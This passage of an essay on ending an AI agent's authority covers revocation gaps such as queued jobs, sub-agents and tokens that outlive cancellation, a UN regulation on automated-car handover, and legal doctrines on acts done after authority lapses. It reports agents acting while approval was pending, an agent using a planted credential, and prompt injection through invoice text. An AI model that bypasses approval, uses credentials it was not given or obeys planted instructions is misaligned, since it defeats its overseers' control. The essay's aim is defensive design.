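When Caesar crossed the boundary of Rome in 60 BC, his imperium ended everywhere because he alone held it. A proconsul's deputies acted on his orders but did not hold his imperium themselves. A token, however, is a string of characters that anybody can copy, and a service accepts each copy as it would the original. By the time the invoice agent requests the payroll folder, its authority could be in a settings file, in two sub-agents and in a job waiting at the bank.

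Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can carry on after the agent that started it has changed its plan, and that a stored result can remain available after an agent loses access to the source. Zhu and Wang list several places where authority can remain:

| What remains | How it can act later | What has to happen to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | A sub-agent uses a token that it got from the first agent's token | The issuer finds and rejects the derived token, and services drop any remembered approval |
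| Queued job | A worker picks it up after the agent has stopped | The worker checks the agent's authority again before acting |
| Scheduled task | A timer starts a new job every night | Somebody disables the timer and accounts for the jobs it has already started |
| Reservation | A provider turns money it has set aside into a payment | The provider checks again before paying and reports the outcome |

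Stopping an agent's program often doesn't stop its work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. In several of them, a tool could finish its action after the toolkit had reported that the run was cancelled or had timed out. In all five toolkits that support human approval, the agent could take an action, such as sending an email, while a parallel step was waiting for approval, so a refusal came too late to prevent that action.

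Khan also ran live models on unmodified toolkits, and actions bypassed the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault did not appear in more natural customer-service tasks, because the models made changes one at a time. His remedy is a gate outside the toolkit that every action must pass through, which blocks a cancelled run's actions even if the tool is still working. It stopped every violation he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. Like any enforcement point, it works only if no action can reach its target by another route.

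#### One identity for each agent

Blocking an agent at a single enforcement point works best if the agent has its own identity, because the block then affects no other agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that automatically revokes an agent the first time it uses a planted credential, which is forfeiture by the definition used here. The researchers tested the gateway against several attacking agents, each with its own signed identity. Three used a planted credential, and the gateway denied all 58 of their later requests while the other agents kept their access.

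In another run, the gateway revoked a legitimate agent. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the planted one, apparently leaked, and used that instead. The test was small, and its attackers were not very capable. All 90 of their attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist, so the lack of any data loss is weak evidence that the defence works.

Surapani and colleagues recommend combining a permanent identity record for each agent with short-lived, narrow permissions. The record can be registered, active, suspended or retired, so a company can end an agent's authority without deleting the evidence of what it did. If every sub-agent's credential also names the agent that created it, changing one agent's record to "suspended" stops credential renewals for that agent and all the sub-agents under it. It does not stop jobs that other companies have already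 accepted.

### Cutting off one source of authority

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper sets out a procedure for the whole problem. Its counterexample is a remote worker program that acts for two sources of authority, A and B. In the invoice case, A could be the finance manager's grant to her agent and B a separate grant from the purchasing department, and the same payment worker would act under both.

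Under A, a job has entered the worker's queue, and a provider has reserved money for it. The company cancels A's task and gets a success message, revokes the token that started the task, and confirms that the local program has exited. All three observations are correct, but the worker then takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a payment.

Shutting down the worker would prevent that payment but also stop valid work under B. Leaving the worker alone would let A's authority continue through a program that only appears to be working for B. The procedure has to stop everything that depends on A, including the queued job, and keep whatever B authorises by itself.

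#### The cut and the fences

1. **The cut.** The issuer permanently retires A's current version number. From then on, nobody can create or widen a permission under the old number. The same step fixes the list of services that have to respond and the list of messages already in transit under A.
2. **The fences.** Each provider verifies the cut and then starts rejecting actions that rely on the old number. It makes this check at the last moment before an action takes effect, like the version check that Shajari placed just before the broker. If the provider accepted an action before its fence was up, it must issue a receipt for it.
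3. **The messages in between.** Every message between services has a unique identifier, and each one sent must match exactly one record of what happened to it. Otherwise two services could both truthfully report that they have no work left while a job is travelling from one to the other.
4. **The verdict.** A verifier combines the providers' reports.

The cut and the fences are separate because the issuer cannot change every provider's behaviour at the same instant. For a short time after the cut, providers may still accept actions under A. The receipts show those actions but do not reverse them.

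To decide which shared work may continue, the system records the smallest sets of sources that would be enough to authorise each piece of work. Zhu and Wang write Σ(*x*) for the collection of such sets for a piece of work *x*. If *a* is the retired source, the rule is:

> *x* may continue only if Σ(*x*) contains a set *W* that is still valid and does not include *a*.

If Σ(*x*) is {{A}, {B}}, either source is enough, so the work can continue under B once A ends. If it is {{A, B}}, the work needed both and has to end. To continue under B, the system must also switch explicitly, by authorising the same remaining operation again with no wider effects. Without that step, somebody could keep using A's authority by relabelling it. Zhou and Zhang describe an earlier design, *VERA* (2026), that likewise lets a shared agent keep its access while one independent source remains valid. Zhu and Wang extend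 the question to jobs and messages sent out before the source ended.

The procedure starts when a controller requests a shutdown. To make it a forfeiture, the company would set that request to trigger automatically when the payroll attempt occurs.

#### Three verdicts

The verifier can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". Quiescent means that A can no longer authorise any new protected action at the listed services, and that the providers have accounted for every relevant action they accepted before their fences. Programs such as the payment worker may still be busy with B's work. Not quiescent means that the verifier has found something specific that could still act, such as an open job. Indeterminate means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

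A long silence never changes a result from indeterminate to quiescent. This rule is stricter than the usual practice of giving up after a few retries and marking the task closed, and it could leave some cases open permanently.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker reports that it has scheduled an action under the old authority, the controller intervenes, and the worker then tries to carry out the action anyway.

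| What the controller did | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted |
| Made the cut but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected |
| Did both, then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| Did both while another process held outdated records | 1 | Rejected |

The worker had scheduled its action before any of the interventions in the first three rows, so the fence explains the different result. In other cases, the verifier returned "indeterminate" when a fence or a provider's evidence was missing, and "not quiescent" when a job or message was still open. In one case, shared work moved successfully from A to B. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records.

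The test ran entirely on local software with simulated actions, and no outside provider took part. It shows that the procedure does what Zhu and Wang designed it to do, but not whether a bank or a cloud service would supply the fences and receipts it needs.

#### What every provider has to supply

Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly declares A quiescent if nine assumptions hold. The issuer must control every new grant, and the records must show which source actually authorised each piece of work. The list of services must be complete, and every protected action at those services must pass a fence. The system must also track each message between services, make any switch to another source in one indivisible step, keep its records through a crash, and use unforgeable signatures. The guarantee that the procedure finishes needs two further assumptions, that all the evidence eventually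 arrives and that the remaining work is finite.

The assumption about fences is the hardest to meet, because it requires cooperation from every provider. Suppose a bank neither lists its outstanding jobs nor lets the company block them. The company receives the same information whether the bank has nothing left to do or has one payment waiting to go out tonight, so any method that declared the authority ended in the first case would also declare it ended in the second. Zhu and Wang conclude that the only sound verdict for such a provider is "indeterminate".

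Current standards for agents fall short of this requirement. Under both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a set of rules for communication between agents, cancelling a task is a request, and Zhu and Wang point out that an acknowledgement does not prove that the underlying work has stopped. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit as organisations face it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A company that governs all the agents in a system can act directly on each one, but once its agents work with other organisations' agents, it cannot act directly on those agents and depends on shared rules.

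The finance manager's company can install fences at its own file service, ledger and payment service, but probably not at the bank. It could instead hold each payment at its own payment service and check the agent's status just before sending the instruction. The bank would then never receive a reusable credential or a long queue of future payments. If the agent crosses the boundary at 15:20, the company would be uncertain only about instructions the bank had already received.

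## Unfinished work, later acts and the return of authority

Suppose the bank had already accepted the 900-euro payment when the invoice agent tried to access the payroll folder at 15:20 and lost its authority. The payment still goes out, because ending the agent's authority does not recall an instruction that a provider has accepted. But the agent can no longer record the payment in the ledger. The next morning, another agent compares the invoices with the ledger, finds no payment recorded for this one and pays it again. The supplier has now received 1,800 euros for a 900-euro invoice, through an error that did not involve the payroll records.

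If the first payment request timed out, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Revoking the agent's grant prevents a retry, as Zhou and Zhang point out, but the company still has to keep a record of the request and ask the service what happened. Ordinary software often repairs half-finished work with a compensating step, such as a refund, but no such step can retrieve information an agent has already sent to an outsider.

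### How an automated car gives up control

Car makers have had to solve a more dangerous version of this problem. They design an automated driving system for particular roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the system's *operational design domain*. When the car leaves that domain, the system has to stop driving, but it cannot give up control abruptly.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed at up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver may use the car's screens for other things but must stay belted in the seat and be able to take over. If the system detects that one of its operating conditions no longer holds, it normally goes through these steps:

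1. It asks the driver to take over. Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop short of the exit if the driver does not respond. For roadworks or missing lane markings, it asks as soon as it detects them.
2. It keeps driving while it waits, and immediately turns off whatever the driver was doing on the car's screens. It may slow down but should not normally stop.
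3. Within 4 seconds it escalates the warning and adds a signal that the driver can feel.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, at the earliest 10 seconds after the first request. After a severe failure it may begin immediately.
5. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
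6. It then switches itself off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start.

If the car stays at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, during the ten-second wait, it travels 361 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 9 seconds and 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres. The system therefore drives for about 19 seconds and 524 metres after its first request.

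This is only partly forfeiture. If the driver takes over in time, leaving the domain just suspends the system, and he can switch it back on once the road and weather allow. The lockout until the next engine start applies only after a minimum risk manoeuvre. Some triggers, such as a snowstorm, are also not the system's own acts.

#### The newer UN rules

The UN's newer rules have not yet changed these timings, which come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. But in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the draft, Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot take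 effect before the end of January 2027. The Council of the EU lists Regulation 157 among many that the forum could amend at the same June meeting.

The draft keeps the general approach. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the draft distinguishes systems that need a "fallback user" to take over from systems that don't. If the fallback user is absent or fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Proposed official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have both kinds of system aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their domain.

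Fixed numbers may matter less under the new rules. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on each manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe, and on monitoring cars in use, than on pass/fail tests.

### A small permission to stop safely

The invoice agent is easier to stop than a car, because an agent that makes no more tool calls usually does no more harm, whereas a car without a driver crashes. The agent needs only enough authority to leave its work in a state that somebody else can take over, rather than ten more seconds of full authority. In the example, that means recording the 900-euro payment, releasing any lock on the ledger and telling the manager what happened.

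The forfeiture monitor described earlier used a variable *q* with two values, "live" and "lost". Safe stopping needs a third value, "closing":

> If *q* is live and the action is out of scope, block it, list the operations the agent has started but not finished, and set *q* to closing. If *q* is closing, allow an action only if it records or cancels an operation on the list. When the list is empty or 60 seconds have passed, set *q* to lost.

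The 60 seconds are arbitrary, and anything still open at the end goes to a person. The agent loses its ordinary authority as soon as *q* changes to closing. After that, it has only a separate, much smaller permission that the company wrote in advance, just as Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to declare in advance which situations will trigger a handover.

A permission like this could easily become a loophole. If the second rule let the agent "finish" its open operations, a compromised agent could start several payments, try the payroll folder and then send the money during the closing phase. The rule must therefore let the agent record a payment if the money has already left, and otherwise only cancel it.

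The list also has to come from the enforcement point's own records, because an agent that wrote the list could add to it. The ledger entry should take the payee and amount from the payment service, so the agent cannot falsify them. If the agent tries anything else while closing, *q* should change directly to lost.

The agent's message to the manager is harder to restrict, because free text can carry confidential data or a new planted instruction. The company can limit its length, send it only to her and keep it away from other agents. She should read it as a claim by an agent that may be compromised.

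Regulation 157 also prohibits the car from automatically switching, when lane keeping turns off, to any other function that keeps steering it or controlling its speed, although emergency braking stays available. The equivalent in the invoice case would be an application that responds to the loss by launching a backup agent with the same permissions.

With these limits, the agent has little left to do. An ordinary program could copy the payment into the ledger and release the lock. That seems better whenever the company can specify the closing steps in advance, because a compromised agent then has only the right to leave a message. Some jobs are harder to close without the agent. If a coding agent loses its authority halfway through moving a customer database, its plan may be the only guide to which records it has moved. The company could pause both copies of the database and have a person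 work from the plan, but its customers would have to wait.

An even better design leaves less unfinished work when authority ends. The payment service could write a "pending" entry in the ledger before it sends each instruction to the bank, and confirm the entry afterwards. If the agent lost its authority between the two steps, the next agent would find the pending entry and check with the bank before paying again.

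### When acts without authority still count

Safe stopping does not settle how to treat acts that get through after the agent loses its authority. If the agent uses its old token to pay a supplier at 15:25, the payment is unauthorized, but the supplier may have delivered the goods with no way of knowing that. Law has often protected people in the supplier's position.

#### The slave who became praetor

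The Roman Digest contains the case of Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave who was elected praetor in Rome. Praetors ran the courts, and a slave had no right to be one. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century AD, asks whether the edicts and rulings Barbarius issued while nobody knew his status should be void.

Ulpian thinks they should all stand, for the sake of the people who had brought cases before the praetor, and calls this the more humane answer. He adds that the Roman people could have given the office to a slave, and would have freed him if they had known he was one.

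The argument from the litigants' interests applies well to the supplier, who, like them, did nothing wrong and could not reasonably have investigated. The argument about what the people would have done is weaker here, because the finance manager might have withdrawn the agent's permissions herself if she had known that it would try the payroll folder.

Medieval jurists argued over whether Barbarius had really been praetor or whether only his acts were valid. The second reading is more useful for agents, because the company can then honour a payment without accepting that the agent still had authority to make it. Barbarius was never entitled to his office, so the invoice agent, which had authority and lost it, more closely resembles Frank Weaver, the Glenville clerk who lost his post by moving away.

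#### The de facto officer doctrine

The court that upheld Weaver's notice applied a version of the *de facto officer* doctrine. Under this doctrine, the acts of someone who openly holds an office with an apparent right to it are valid for the public, even if his appointment was defective or his term had ended. The doctrine protects the people who dealt with him but does not give him a right to keep the office.

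The US Supreme Court set one limit on the de facto officer doctrine in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). A Tennessee law had created a board of county commissioners, which issued bonds to support a railway. The state's courts later held the law unconstitutional. Norton, who held some of the bonds, argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers. The Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer when the office itself does not exist, so the bonds were void.

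In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard objected during his appeal that two of the military judges hearing it had not been properly appointed. The government argued that their decision should stand anyway. The Supreme Court disagreed and gave him a new hearing because he had raised the defect in time.

The case of a revoked token resembles Weaver's, since the company did create the agent and give it authority. A token for an agent the company never created is closer to the case of the Tennessee board. Ryder's case suggests that protection should also stop once somebody has raised the problem. A service that has received a revocation message no longer relies on the token innocently.

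#### Authority that outlasts a dismissal

Private law has a similar rule for agents in the legal sense, meaning people who act for somebody else. Suppose the finance manager tells a supplier that her assistant can approve its invoices. She dismisses him on Monday without telling the supplier, and on Tuesday he approves another invoice. His actual authority ended on Monday, but he still had *apparent authority* on Tuesday, so his approval binds the company.

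Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law published in 2006, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. Apparent authority ends when it is no longer reasonable for the outsider to believe that the agent still has actual authority. That belief must also be traceable to something the principal said or did, so a stranger cannot create apparent authority simply by claiming to work for the company.

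Roman law reached a comparable result. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook, considers debtors who repay a steward without knowing that his master has freed him and that he no longer collects the money. Strictly speaking, they have paid the wrong person, but their debt is discharged.

Section 3.11 does not apply directly to an AI agent because, according to a comment elsewhere in the same *Restatement*, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. This does not help a company escape responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information about fares that its website chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

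### Does a service deserve the same protection?

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the law of agency and the economics of delegation to guide how society should design and regulate AI agents. Kolt asks early in the article who should be liable when an agent causes harm. Kolt also warns that monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for unfaithful agents, may not work well on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

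Speed matters particularly for lapsed tokens, because an agent could make thousands of calls before its token expires, whereas a dismissed assistant might approve one or two invoices before the supplier hears about the dismissal. A rule that upheld every call could cost the company far more than apparent authority normally does.

Many of those calls would involve no outsider. The ledger and the file service belong to the company, so nobody else relied on the token, and the company can reverse the entries without being unfair to anyone. The question of protecting outsiders arises only when an outside service or a supplier has acted on what the agent did.

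For those cases, American payment law offers a more detailed model than section 3.11. Under Article 4A of the *Uniform Commercial Code*, which governs most business wire transfers, a bank may treat an unauthorised payment order as the customer's own if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone the customer had ever entrusted with such payments nor from anyone who gained access through a source the customer controlled.

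The words "at any time" in that exception cover people whose authority has since ended. The drafters had people in mind, but the same reasoning points to the company in the invoice case. It gave the agent the credential, and only the company knew about the payroll attempt.

A token's lifetime also affects what a service can reasonably believe. If the company issues a 60-minute token that services can check without contacting the company, it in effect tells them that they may rely on the token for 60 minutes. But a service that agreed to check with the company before each payment and skipped the check relied on less evidence than it had promised to obtain.

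| Who relied on the agent's act | What could they have checked? | Who should bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier paid for goods it delivered | Almost nothing | The company |
| Bank with no way to check the agent's status | The agreed security procedure | The company, if the bank followed the procedure |
| Outside service that skipped an agreed status check | Whether the agent had lost its authority | The service |
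| Outside service that had received a revocation | Its own records | The service |

The strongest objection to protecting services this way is that it rewards ignorance. A bank that never builds a way to receive revocations can always say it did not know about them, and banks would have less reason to install the fences that Zhu and Wang's procedure needs. Making a service bear every loss would give it a reason to install them, but would also make it pay for a mistake that only the company could detect.

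*Delegation Rights* suggests barring online platforms from shutting out a user's agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets verifiable requirements such as explicit authorisation, revocability and auditable records. A similar compromise could protect services that accept revocations and apply them within a stated time. They would be protected for acts within that time, while other services would bear more of the risk. This would fit Kolt's view that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure.

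A rule can uphold a payment without upholding everything connected with it. For example, the supplier can keep its 900 euros while the company records that the agent acted without authority and leaves the agent's permissions cancelled.

### Giving authority back

After the company has dealt with the unfinished work, the finance manager may want the agent to continue. There are still invoices to reconcile before 18:00, and the payroll attempt may have had an innocent explanation.

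Finding that no crossing took place is different from deciding to give authority back. Suppose the enforcement point had an outdated folder list and treated an invoice folder as payroll. The agent then never left its scope, and the company should correct the record and restore the agent's earlier permissions. The New York court did something similar when it reinstated James Curry as district attorney after finding no proof that he had moved away. If a program can verify the error, such as a wrong clock or a misnamed folder, it can make this correction without a person.

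If the boundary was really crossed, returning authority requires a new grant. Someone who could have made the original grant has to make it, here the finance manager or a person she has chosen to do this. The agent, its sub-agents and any program that acts on its instructions must not be able to restore the authority.

#### What evidence should she need?

Under Regulation 157, lane keeping can start only if the driver switches it on deliberately while belted and available to take over. The system must also have passed its self-check and have no relevant fault, the data recorder must be working, and the car must be in suitable conditions on the right kind of road. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver must also restart the engine before lane keeping can start again.

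A restart takes a few seconds, so it is a weak barrier, but it shows that somebody is there, and the lockout often followed a stop made because nobody responded. A restart would be poor evidence about an agent that may be following planted instructions, because restarting the agent leaves the instruction in the invoice.

The manager needs to know what prompted the agent's payroll request. If the agent made it to follow up the odd ledger entry, she could tell it to mark such entries as unmatched and let it continue. If a sentence in an invoice prompted it, she should first remove that invoice and check what else the agent did after reading it. The enforcement point's log and the original documents are better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which a compromised agent could invent.

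She also has to know that the old authority has ended. If a sub-agent still has a token from before 15:20 when she makes a new grant, two sets of permissions will be in use, and the log may not show which one a payment was made under. The new grant should have its own version number so that old tokens and queued jobs do not become valid again.

The spending limit must carry over too. By 15:20 the agent had paid out 3,100 euros and the bank had accepted another 900, leaving 1,000 of the original 5,000. If the new grant started again at 5,000, crossing the boundary would let the agent spend a total of 9,000 euros in one afternoon.

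The manager could restore the agent's permissions in stages, first letting it read and then letting it make payments once she has checked a sample of its work. A few correct invoices show that the agent can still do the work, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond to the next planted instruction.

#### Renewals and exemptions

Automatic renewal would make the loss of authority brief and allow the repeated attempts that the rule is meant to limit. Suppose the company's application replaces a stopped agent with an identical one after 30 seconds. Between 15:20 and 18:00, it could make 320 replacements, each of which could try the payroll folder once.

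Routine human approval has much the same effect. A manager who receives restoration requests every ten minutes may start approving them as readily as Claude Code's users approved ordinary requests. Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing such requests by reusing an approval while its conditions hold. This is sensible for ordinary tool calls, but an approval from before the crossing should not count towards restoration, because the crossing is the reason for a new decision. They also recommend showing the user what extra access a request would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. For a restoration, the manager should also see how many times the same task has lost its authority, because repeated losses suggest that the agent is unsafe or that the company has drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

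Some tasks need an exception. If the November reconciliation requires one payroll record, the manager can let this agent read that record once before 18:00. The request then stays inside the boundary, and the agent loses no permissions. This resembles the Roman votes that let a named commander keep his imperium in the city for the day of his triumph. Augustus's exemption had no such limit.

A standing exemption is more convenient because nobody has to ask again. A company might exempt its maintenance agent from every folder rule, since that agent often has to repair things in unexpected places. But the agent would then have the widest access and be the only one that could never lose access by crossing a boundary, so it would be the best target for anyone planting instructions.
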